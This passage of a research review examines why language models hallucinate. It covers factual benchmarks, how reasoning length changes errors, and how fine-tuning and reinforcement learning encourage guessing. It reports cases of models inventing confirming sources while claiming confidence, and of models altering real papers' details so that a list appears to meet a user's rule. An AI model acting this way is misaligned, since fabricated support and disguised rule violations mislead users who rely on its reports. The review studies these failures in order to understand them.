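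A year earlier, the companies' positions were nearly the opposite. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Anthropic's models led because they hallucinated least, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did because of their accuracy. Anthropic now leads on accuracy, and Google has the lowest hallucination rates among large models. Whether a company's models are cautious or talkative evidently changes quickly.

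*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the blog arrowtsx.dev, blames model size for hallucinations, arguing that very large models learn to always have an answer. It cites hallucination rates from the original AA-Omniscience of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with less than half as many. But the same post estimates that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are similar in size, and their rates are 86% and 36%. Size alone doesn't explain that difference, which presumably comes from how the developers train the models.

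### Invented microbes and obscure paintings

Questions about things that do not exist are a cleaner test of whether models hold back from answering, since more knowledge cannot supply a right answer. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, gave 57 models 200 made-up names of bacteria. A quarter were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and a quarter were pseudo-Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*. The rest combined a real genus or species name with an invented one, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*. The models had to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or reply "NA" if the name was not real or they had no information.

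Any reply other than "NA" counted as an error. The models made errors in 33.6% of all replies, ranging from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a small model from Meta. The full-size gpt-5 made errors in 2.5% of its replies. It missed four more names out of 200 than gpt-5-nano, a difference that chance could easily produce. There is stronger evidence that gpt-5-nano did at least as well as gpt-5, despite being much smaller and less knowledgeable. Small size alone did not prevent errors, since the worst model was also small.

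The study measures whether models overrate their knowledge of invented species, which is narrower than factual error. A model that rated its knowledge of *Solispira lumina* as "limited" had overrated it, but had not yet stated a false fact about the organism. A model could also score perfectly by answering "NA" to everything. When Münch and colleagues gave 22 models the names of 3,884 real species, gpt-5-nano and the older GPT-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the others. Some of gpt-5-nano's success with invented names may therefore come from general caution, which is a drawback when the species is real. GPT-4o-mini erred in the other direction, rating its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 of the real species, compared with 111 for GPT-4.

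Models may also make fewer errors about invented names than about real but obscure items. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a side experiment of 350 short questions. Some questions asked about real artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries and real research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about made-up artworks and papers. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and to give false answers about the obscure ones.

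Their explanation is that a made-up title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves a faint trace that makes a guess look worthwhile but isn't enough to make it right. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment did not examine the models' internals or their training data. It fits OpenAI's Māori example, in which the model with partial knowledge has the harder task. It also suggests that a model that rejects 99.5% of invented bacteria may do much worse on real species that few people have studied.

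### Long answers with citations

Models can easily abstain on short questions, but people often ask chatbots for longer answers. The main HalluHard benchmark consists of 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A typical research question is how survival analysis deals with incomplete observations. One programming task is to list five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking protocol, so a model that knows only four may invent the fifth.

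After each of the model's first two replies, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations. In the runs without search, the model must produce those citations from memory.

Another language model then grades the replies on law, research and medicine. It picks out individual claims, searches the web for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support what the model wrote. One failed claim in the paper is about SimpleQA. The model cited the right source but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA requires answers that don't change. For each subject, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening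 questions and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per model.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number of claims checked. For programming, the grader instead fails a whole reply if it contains any non-existent package, import or function call. The benchmark's average mixes these two measures.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
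|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, but its detailed results show that rate only for Opus 4.5. The rate for GPT-5.2-thinking was 38.2%. Both were leading models when the paper appeared in February 2026, but several generations have followed, so the figures are not direct evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison also covers only two companies. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their grader could not open the links it returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search.

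Search helped a great deal with research and medicine, but Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on programming and GPT-5.2-thinking slightly worse on law. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's went beyond what the cited source supported. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have cited some papers based only on a summary.

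HalluHard measures whether a reader could verify a claim from its source, which is a stricter requirement than truth and a reasonable one for a legal brief. A true statement with the wrong citation fails, so an 84% failure rate doesn't mean that 84% of what Opus 4.5 wrote about research was false.

The capability explanation fits the results on this benchmark better. Without search, the average rate falls from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 follow the same order, at 79.5%, 65.6% and 60.0%. When a task pushes every model to make detailed claims, a model that knows more gets more of them right, and caution makes less difference to the results.

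On the questions that require citations, failure rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. The model's input includes its earlier replies, so it can repeat a false citation from one of them. On programming questions, failure rates fell over the conversation, apparently because the requests became narrower.

### The conflicting results for GLM-5.2

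GLM-5.2 seems to be much more cautious on AA-Omniscience than on HalluHard, with reported hallucination rates of 28% and 74.8%. Neither figure is very reliable. The 28% comes from the blog post by arrowtsx.dev, which took it from the Artificial Analysis site in June 2026, and is for the original version of the benchmark. The HalluHard paper does not include the 74.8% figure. It reports 77.1% for GLM-4.7-thinking, an older model in the same family, so a rate near 75% for GLM-5.2 is at least believable.

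The two figures could both be right, because the benchmarks calculate the rate differently. Given 100 hard questions, a model might get 30 right and 20 wrong, and abstain on 50. AA-Omniscience divides the 20 errors by the 70 questions that the model did not get right, for a hallucination rate of 29%. HalluHard counts only claims that the model makes, so it would leave out the abstentions and divide the 20 errors by the 50 questions the model answered, for a rate of 40%.

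Now suppose the prompt asks for a full discussion with references, and the model no longer abstains. If one in ten of its 50 extra answers is right, it has 35 right and 65 wrong, so its error rate is 65% even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Having to cite sources from memory would raise the rate further, because some of the 35 correct statements would come with faulty references.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the features of the two tests are real. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on short questions than in long conversations. A model can naturally decline a single question about an obscure painting, but in the middle of an essay on cancer drugs, it would have to interrupt itself to admit that it doesn't remember which guideline a recommendation came from. A low rate on AA-Omniscience is therefore good evidence about how a model handles single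 factual questions, but weak evidence about its reports and essays.

### Mistakes in grading, leaked questions and the wording of prompts

Graders and reference answers are sometimes wrong. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. That is much smaller than the 49-point difference in error rates between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but larger than the two-point difference in their accuracy. Faulty questions matter most when scores are near 100%. GPT-5-thinking scores 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, and a model that scored 100% would have to reproduce some of the test's mistakes.

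Long answers are harder to grade than short ones. To check HalluHard's grader, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours on just over 120 claims from ten replies. The grader agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. On the second question, the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The grader is therefore accurate enough to show that search helps Opus 4.5 with research questions, where the difference is 54 points, but not accurate enough to reliably rank two models that are three points apart. Its accuracy is also somewhat less certain in other subjects, because all ten replies came from one subject. Changing the grader can also change scores when the models stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly,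 although the rankings stayed largely consistent.

Leaked questions cause a different problem. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall the answers from the test itself. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, so newer models' higher accuracy on it may partly reflect this. Artificial Analysis keeps most of AA-Omniscience private and compares scores on the public and private questions. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This suggests that the two sets are well matched, but the comparison dates from the launch of version 1.1, when the public questions had had little time to leak. Repeating it with models trained after that date would better show whether leaks raise scores.

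The wording of the prompt can change results as much as the choice of model. Münch and colleagues tried three prompts of increasing detail on the invented bacteria. Llama-3-8b-instruct, a small Meta model, claimed knowledge of 98% of them with the shortest prompt, 97.5% with the next and 74% with the longest. The second and third prompts both included an instruction to reply "NA" to unrecognized names, but adding it in the second prompt made almost no difference to this model. The larger drop came with the third prompt, which also defined each level of knowledge by such things as the number of scientific articles and genome sequences. For larger models such as GPT-4, the error rate was at most 1.5% with all three prompts.

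Abstention rates can vary between runs even on a simple question-and-answer test. What appears to be the same small GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions in OpenAI's figures and on 63% in the run by Kalai and colleagues, with no instruction to guess in either run. An eleven-point gap between two different models would look like a real difference in caution.

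## Experiments that change how long a model reasons

Benchmark tables compare models that differ in size, training data and other respects, so they cannot isolate the effect of a reasoning trace. Many recent models have a setting that turns the trace off or lengthens it without changing the weights. Researchers can ask one model the same questions under several settings, and any difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from the setting. The two main studies of this kind seem to disagree about whether reasoning makes factual answers better or worse.

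### Turning reasoning on

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B without search, with reasoning on and off. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions are built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right.

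Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model gets a question right in 3% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, pass@*k* is 1 − 0.97^*k*, which is about 26% for ten attempts and about 95% for a hundred. If the model never produces the right answer, pass@*k* is zero for every *k*. Pass@100 therefore shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all.

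Reasoning raised pass@k over direct answering for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. Pass@k nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Reasoning seems to have brought up answers that the models almost never gave without it. If it had only made fairly likely answers more frequent, the gap would have closed at high *k*, because direct answering would eventually have reached the same answers.

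A model that guesses a different year every time can score well on pass@100, since one guess may be right by luck. Gekhman and colleagues limited this problem on EntityQuestions by choosing relations with many possible answers, such as authors and spouses. Calderon and colleagues also ruled out more varied answers as the main reason thinking helps. A more serious limitation is that pass@k counts only successes, so a model can raise its score while giving many more wrong answers.

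Few of these questions require reasoning in the usual sense. In SimpleQA Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions depend on a single fact, and accuracy did not improve more on the complex questions than on the simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison. The improvement must therefore come mostly from better recall. Calderon and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. In models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not state directly, and at most 20% of those it had not stored.

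### How a trace helps a model recall a fact

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations for why reasoning improves accuracy, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that a longer trace gives the network more computation before it has to answer, whatever the words are. They replaced each trace with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, the model got 26.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions right, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. On EntityQuestions, its accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so running the model in its reasoning mode does not explain all of the gain.

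One test question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning, even though its trace only restated the question and planned a search it could not run. The repeated filler also produced 2018, while the single phrase produced a wrong answer.

On SimpleQA Verified, results improved as filler increased to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

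The other explanation is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues used a second model to extract the facts from each trace and delete any that repeated the question or gave away an answer. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning, while filler of the same length recovered much less. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the earlier kings from its own trace.

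Gekhman and colleagues credit the recalled facts with most of the benefit of reasoning, but that depends on how the benefit is measured. For a single answer, real traces scored about 28% and 57%, only slightly above the filler's 26% and 55% on nearly the same questions. The gap was larger on their summary measure, which gives more weight to results from large numbers of samples.

Models may not write the most useful reasoning traces by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of closed-book questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction improved recall, although it is unnecessary for mathematics or coding.

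### False facts inside the trace

When a model primes itself by recalling facts, some of those facts may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each fact separately in 100 traces per question. They spot-checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. The table separates traces with only true facts from those with at least one false fact.

| Question set | Right final answers when all facts were true | Right final answers when at least one fact was false |
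|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could account for much of this difference, since they tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces with and without false facts within each question, using only questions with at least ten traces of each kind. They plotted one success rate against the other and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference.

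This evidence is weaker than the pooled percentages suggest. Chance variation also flattens a fitted line, especially when a group has as few as ten traces, so some of the slope's shortfall from 1 may be noise. The comparison also doesn't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because both could come from the same faulty association in the weights.

*PHRBench* (2026) tested the effect of false text more directly by comparing models' accuracy when the text added to a question was truthful and when it was hallucinated. On physics questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 72.5% with truthful text and 57.3% with hallucinated text, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 70.0% and 60.2%. False text can therefore mislead a strong model, although text added by an experimenter may affect a model somewhat differently from a false statement it generates itself.

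Before reasoning models were common, researchers had described errors that build on earlier errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so ignorance doesn't explain most of those false claims. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern *hallucination snowballing*, in which a model over-commits to an early mistake and makes further ones it would otherwise have avoided.

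An early error stays in the text that the model continues from, as with the false citations that models repeated in HalluHard. In the 2023 experiments, models answered first and then explained. In a reasoning trace, the reasoning comes first, which gives the model a chance to drop a bad idea before answering. But candidate answers often appear early in a trace too, and the rest of the trace may then only support them.

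Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system kept only the better traces. On SimpleQA Verified, the estimate rose from 27.9% to 30.2% when they kept only traces that recalled facts, and to 31.3% when those facts also had to be true. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8% under the same two conditions. These gains are useful, but each check used a web search, and a system with that kind of access would usually do better to look up the original question.

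### Making the trace longer

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, mostly compared shorter with longer reasoning. They tested 12 models without search on 800 SimpleQA questions and on the 824 questions of FRAMES. Many FRAMES questions combine several facts, as in the one about which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. For some models they raised an effort setting or a limit on reasoning tokens. For others they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

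Accuracy rose consistently with longer reasoning in only one of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly because its smallest limit stopped it before it finished reasoning. On FRAMES, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and its small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gained about five points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort, although their reasoning traces tripled in length. Traces from o4-mini grew tenfold with almost no change in accuracy.

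The error share rose clearly in four models, fell in two and showed no steady trend in the other six. On SimpleQA, it rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

Most of these changes came from whether the model chose to answer. When Zhao and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b from low to high reasoning effort, 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 76.5%. When longer reasoning eliminated one of Grok-3 mini's errors on SimpleQA, the model abstained in 93.1% of cases and gave the right answer in 6.9%.

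### From "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure"

Zhao and colleagues publish two complete traces of gpt-oss-20b reasoning about when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence association. The right answer is 1993. In the prompt, they tell the model to answer only if it is sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 in a few lines, wrote "I'm uncertain", and abstained. At high effort, it went much further:

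1. It suggested 2008 and then 2004, and stated that AAAI had begun naming fellows in 2001. This must be false if Mylopoulos became one in 1993, and it ruled out the right answer.
2. It wrote that AAAI had recognized him "maybe in 2005".
3. It produced a sentence announcing his 2005 fellowship, as something it recalled reading, and added, "That might be correct."
4. It imagined an entry on his CV, "Fellow of AAAI (2005)", and wrote, "Yes I think that is correct".
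5. It proposed to "cross-check with other sources", and then described AAAI's own list for 2005 as including his name.
6. It wrote, "I'm fairly sure it's 2005", and gave that as its answer.

The model had no announcement, CV or list to read, so none of these added independent evidence. In its trace, the model returned several times to the instruction to answer only if sure, and each time it then invented more support.

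Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, by analogy with people who look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A simpler explanation may be enough. After "2005" has appeared several times beside the man's name in the trace, the model is more likely to generate it again. One trace doesn't show how common this is, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reaches an answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, for example, even filler text helped.

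Without a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer how large a bond Jeffrey Epstein posted in Florida in July 2006. With a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, the model ran out of tokens and answered "I don't know". With a limit of 512, the summary of its reasoning described a mental simulation of a search, with invented confirmation of a $2 million figure from CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents. The reference answer is $3,000.

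This example also shows that the model can abstain because its reasoning trace is unfinished, so its low error share at 256 tokens is not necessarily a sign of good judgement.

### Wider recall and readier answers

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Zhao and colleagues also found that reasoning usually helped when compared with little or no reasoning. The table gives their SimpleQA results, with abstentions calculated from the other two figures. Reasoning can't be turned off completely in GPT-5 mini, so its first figure is for minimal effort and its second for low effort.

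| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Abstained, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 28.6% | 29.1% → 59.3% | 58.3% → 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 27.8% | 37.5% → 46.0% | 39.5% → 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

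With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 46 more questions in every hundred, for a net increase of 16 right answers and 30 wrong ones. About the same share of its answers were right (33%, compared with 30% without reasoning), but it gave twice as many. Gekhman and colleagues tested the same model on similar questions. Their measure counts only the additional right answers, so they found a clear benefit, while Zhao and colleagues also found a drawback.

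Some of Gemini's 16-point gain may come from saying "I don't know" less often rather than from better recall. Without reasoning, it answered 12.6% of questions correctly in Zhao and colleagues' experiment and 20.6% in Gekhman and colleagues'. With reasoning, it answered about 28% correctly in both. The question selections differ, but Gemini probably scored lower without reasoning in Zhao and colleagues' experiment because they invited it to say "I don't know", and it did so on some questions it could have answered.

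Turning reasoning on can have the opposite effect from extending it. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from minimal to low cut its error share from 82.4% to 40.6%, but raising it from low to high increased that share by more than 15 points. Either comparison alone would mislead a developer about whether reasoning prevents or causes hallucination.

The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on how often a model abstains without it. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B rarely abstained without reasoning and abstained much more with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained often without reasoning and less with it. A cautious model has more declined questions that could turn into errors than a model that attempts nearly everything. Qwen3-14B doesn't fit this pattern, because it abstained on nearly half the questions without reasoning and on even more with it. The prompts also differed between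 models, so the pattern still needs testing.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. Jung and Gonen asked models about more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". On a subset of the terms, gpt-oss-20b supplied information in 55.0% of replies to questions about dates at low effort, but in 30.5% at medium effort. For questions about places, the share fell from 72.7% to 43.9%. The same model's errors on SimpleQA rose with effort. But on the *PhantomBench* questions it abstained much less often at low effort, and there was no true answer to recall. Jung and Gonen also left out replies in which the model used up its token limit before answering, which may have removed some of its most confused traces.

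Thinking can raise a model's average accuracy while making some of its right answers wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with thinking on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking corrected wrong answers to 11.7% of the questions but made right answers wrong on 7.5%, for a net gain of 4.2 percentage points. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, thinking still made right answers wrong on 6.3%. Some of these changes would occur anyway, since a model's answers can vary from run to run, but the newly wrong answers often followed phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

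Thinking can also make models more likely to give a definite verdict when they judge statements. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models looked for hallucinations in text they had not written. With thinking on, they caught more hallucinations and gave fewer "uncertain" verdicts.

### Requests that leave no room to abstain

If reasoning affects whether a model answers, its effect may differ when the prompt demands an answer. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known, peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The request was deliberately hard to satisfy, because most of the famous papers on these topics appeared at conferences or as preprints. The models had no outside tools, and the prompt required them to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers. Twenty students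 then looked up the listed articles on Google Scholar.

With reasoning off or at its minimum, 74.8% of GPT-5.2's entries and 66.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's were real papers of the wrong kind. With reasoning, these shares fell to 13.2% and 26.0%. But in 11–13% of entries, the reasoning models changed a real paper's details so that it looked like a journal article, for example by attributing a NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal. Another 11–12% of entries were completely made up.

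Niimi argues that reasoning replaces honest violations of a user's rule with distortions that are difficult to detect. If the user asks for only journal articles, a model that lists a conference paper breaks the rule but states nothing false about where the paper appeared. If it instead lists a real paper with the wrong journal, the entry satisfies the rule but is false, and the error is harder to spot because the title and authors are correct.

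That is too pessimistic about GPT-5.2. By Niimi's figures, more than 60% of its entries were in none of the three error categories when it reasoned, compared with at most a quarter when it didn't. Its average authenticity score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose slightly from 1.48 to 1.56, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 1.57 to 1.37. The experiment also gives little evidence of what either model would do if it could return six articles and explain that it knew of no others.

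### Results from newer models

Larger and newer models have gained more accuracy from longer reasoning than most of the models in Zhao and colleagues' study. In an earlier set of AA-Omniscience results from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 28% of questions correctly at minimal effort, 37% at low, 39% at medium and 41% at high. Most of its gain came between minimal and low effort. But GPT-5.2 rose from 38% at medium effort to 44% at its highest setting, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 47% at low to 56% at high.

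Among the models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 does not show the rise in errors that Zhao and colleagues found in some models. In the current results from Artificial Analysis, it got 77%, 78% and 79% right at its high, xhigh and max settings, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67. Its error share therefore stayed at 12–13%, and the extra reasoning produced slightly more correct answers without more errors.

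In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on open-weight models, using 791,060 mostly obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Turning on thinking in Gemma 4 12B, a recent Google model, raised its accuracy on the Arabic questions from 8.5% to 11.9% and lowered its error share from 90.3% to 87.8%. They also varied the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B, the larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, on a sample of the facts.

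| Effort (Arabic questions) | Average reasoning tokens | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 370 | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| High | 1,499 | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% |

Aijaz and colleagues write that their findings go in the same direction as those of Zhao and colleagues, but in these figures the error share falls as effort rises. This may be because the model rarely abstained, so it had almost no declined questions left to attempt. The results at high effort also make the model look somewhat better than it is, because nearly half of the samples at that setting ran out of tokens during reasoning, and the analysis excludes questions with too few finished answers.

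None of this establishes a general trade-off between reasoning well and stating facts reliably. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, examined 58 sources for evidence of one. They found no comparison under matched conditions establishing that an intervention both improved a model's reasoning and made it less factually reliable.

Much of the extra reasoning goes to questions where it is unlikely to help. On Arabic questions, Gemma 4 12B wrote an average of 1,062 reasoning tokens about facts it did not know and 561 about facts it did. For gpt-oss-120B, the averages were 412 and 210, while Qwen3.6-35B showed no such difference. At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens that these models wrote about unknown facts led to a wrong answer. That figure is partly true by definition, because Aijaz and colleagues counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter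 of a model's answers were right. The definition does not account for the difference in length, however, and for two of the three models an unusually long trace was a sign that the model did not know the fact.

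## Experiments that change how a model is trained

Training changes a model's weights, unlike changing a reasoning setting, so an experimenter can compare a model's answers before and after a training step to see what that step did. Researchers have blamed two kinds of training for hallucination, both of which come after pretraining. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

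### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to say which county a small township is in, but the model never learned that fact in pretraining. This trains the model to state something it has no basis for. A common conjecture is that enough examples like this teach a model to make things up in general.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, collecting its most likely answer and 16 sampled answers each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

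The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly along a straight line:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

When half the training examples are known to the model and half are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%. The drop in accuracy was much larger when every example was unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model had known best was 95.6% when training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm.

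Later work has changed the explanation for the fall in accuracy. The model could have learned to guess, or it could have lost facts it used to know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in small open models, where accuracy fell by about 15 points. They then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

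Training on a million realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known by 39 points, while training on the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 new facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. If the training had taught a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have done the same harm. Most of the damage therefore seems to be interference, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer about Milan. This is a loss of recall rather than a change in how the model decides whether to answer.

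Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions the model used to get right, so their experiment provides little evidence about questions it could never answer. The habit explanation may still hold for those questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 analysis in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unknown examples in their fine-tuning data.

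Two changes to training can reduce this interference. In *self-distillation*, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalizes the model as its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. When the new facts are unwanted, the developer can update only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. This gave a held-out accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned only 1% of the new facts.

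### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with a reasoning trace and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
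3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive result more likely and the text of attempts with a negative result less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets about +1.73, while the abstention and each wrong answer get about −0.58. This creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues find in benchmarks, except that these rewards directly change the model's weights.

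If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the method makes no adjustment. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes from problems the model sometimes solves, where trying is often right. This causes harm if the habit of trying carries over to questions the model has no way to answer.

### Unanswerable mathematics problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether the habit carries over. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems with a right-or-wrong reward. They then gave the models problems that have no answer.

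The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini create these problems by removing or blurring an essential detail in the originals. In one original, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers whose average is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. Without the words "starting with 1", many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, although it had been instructed to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

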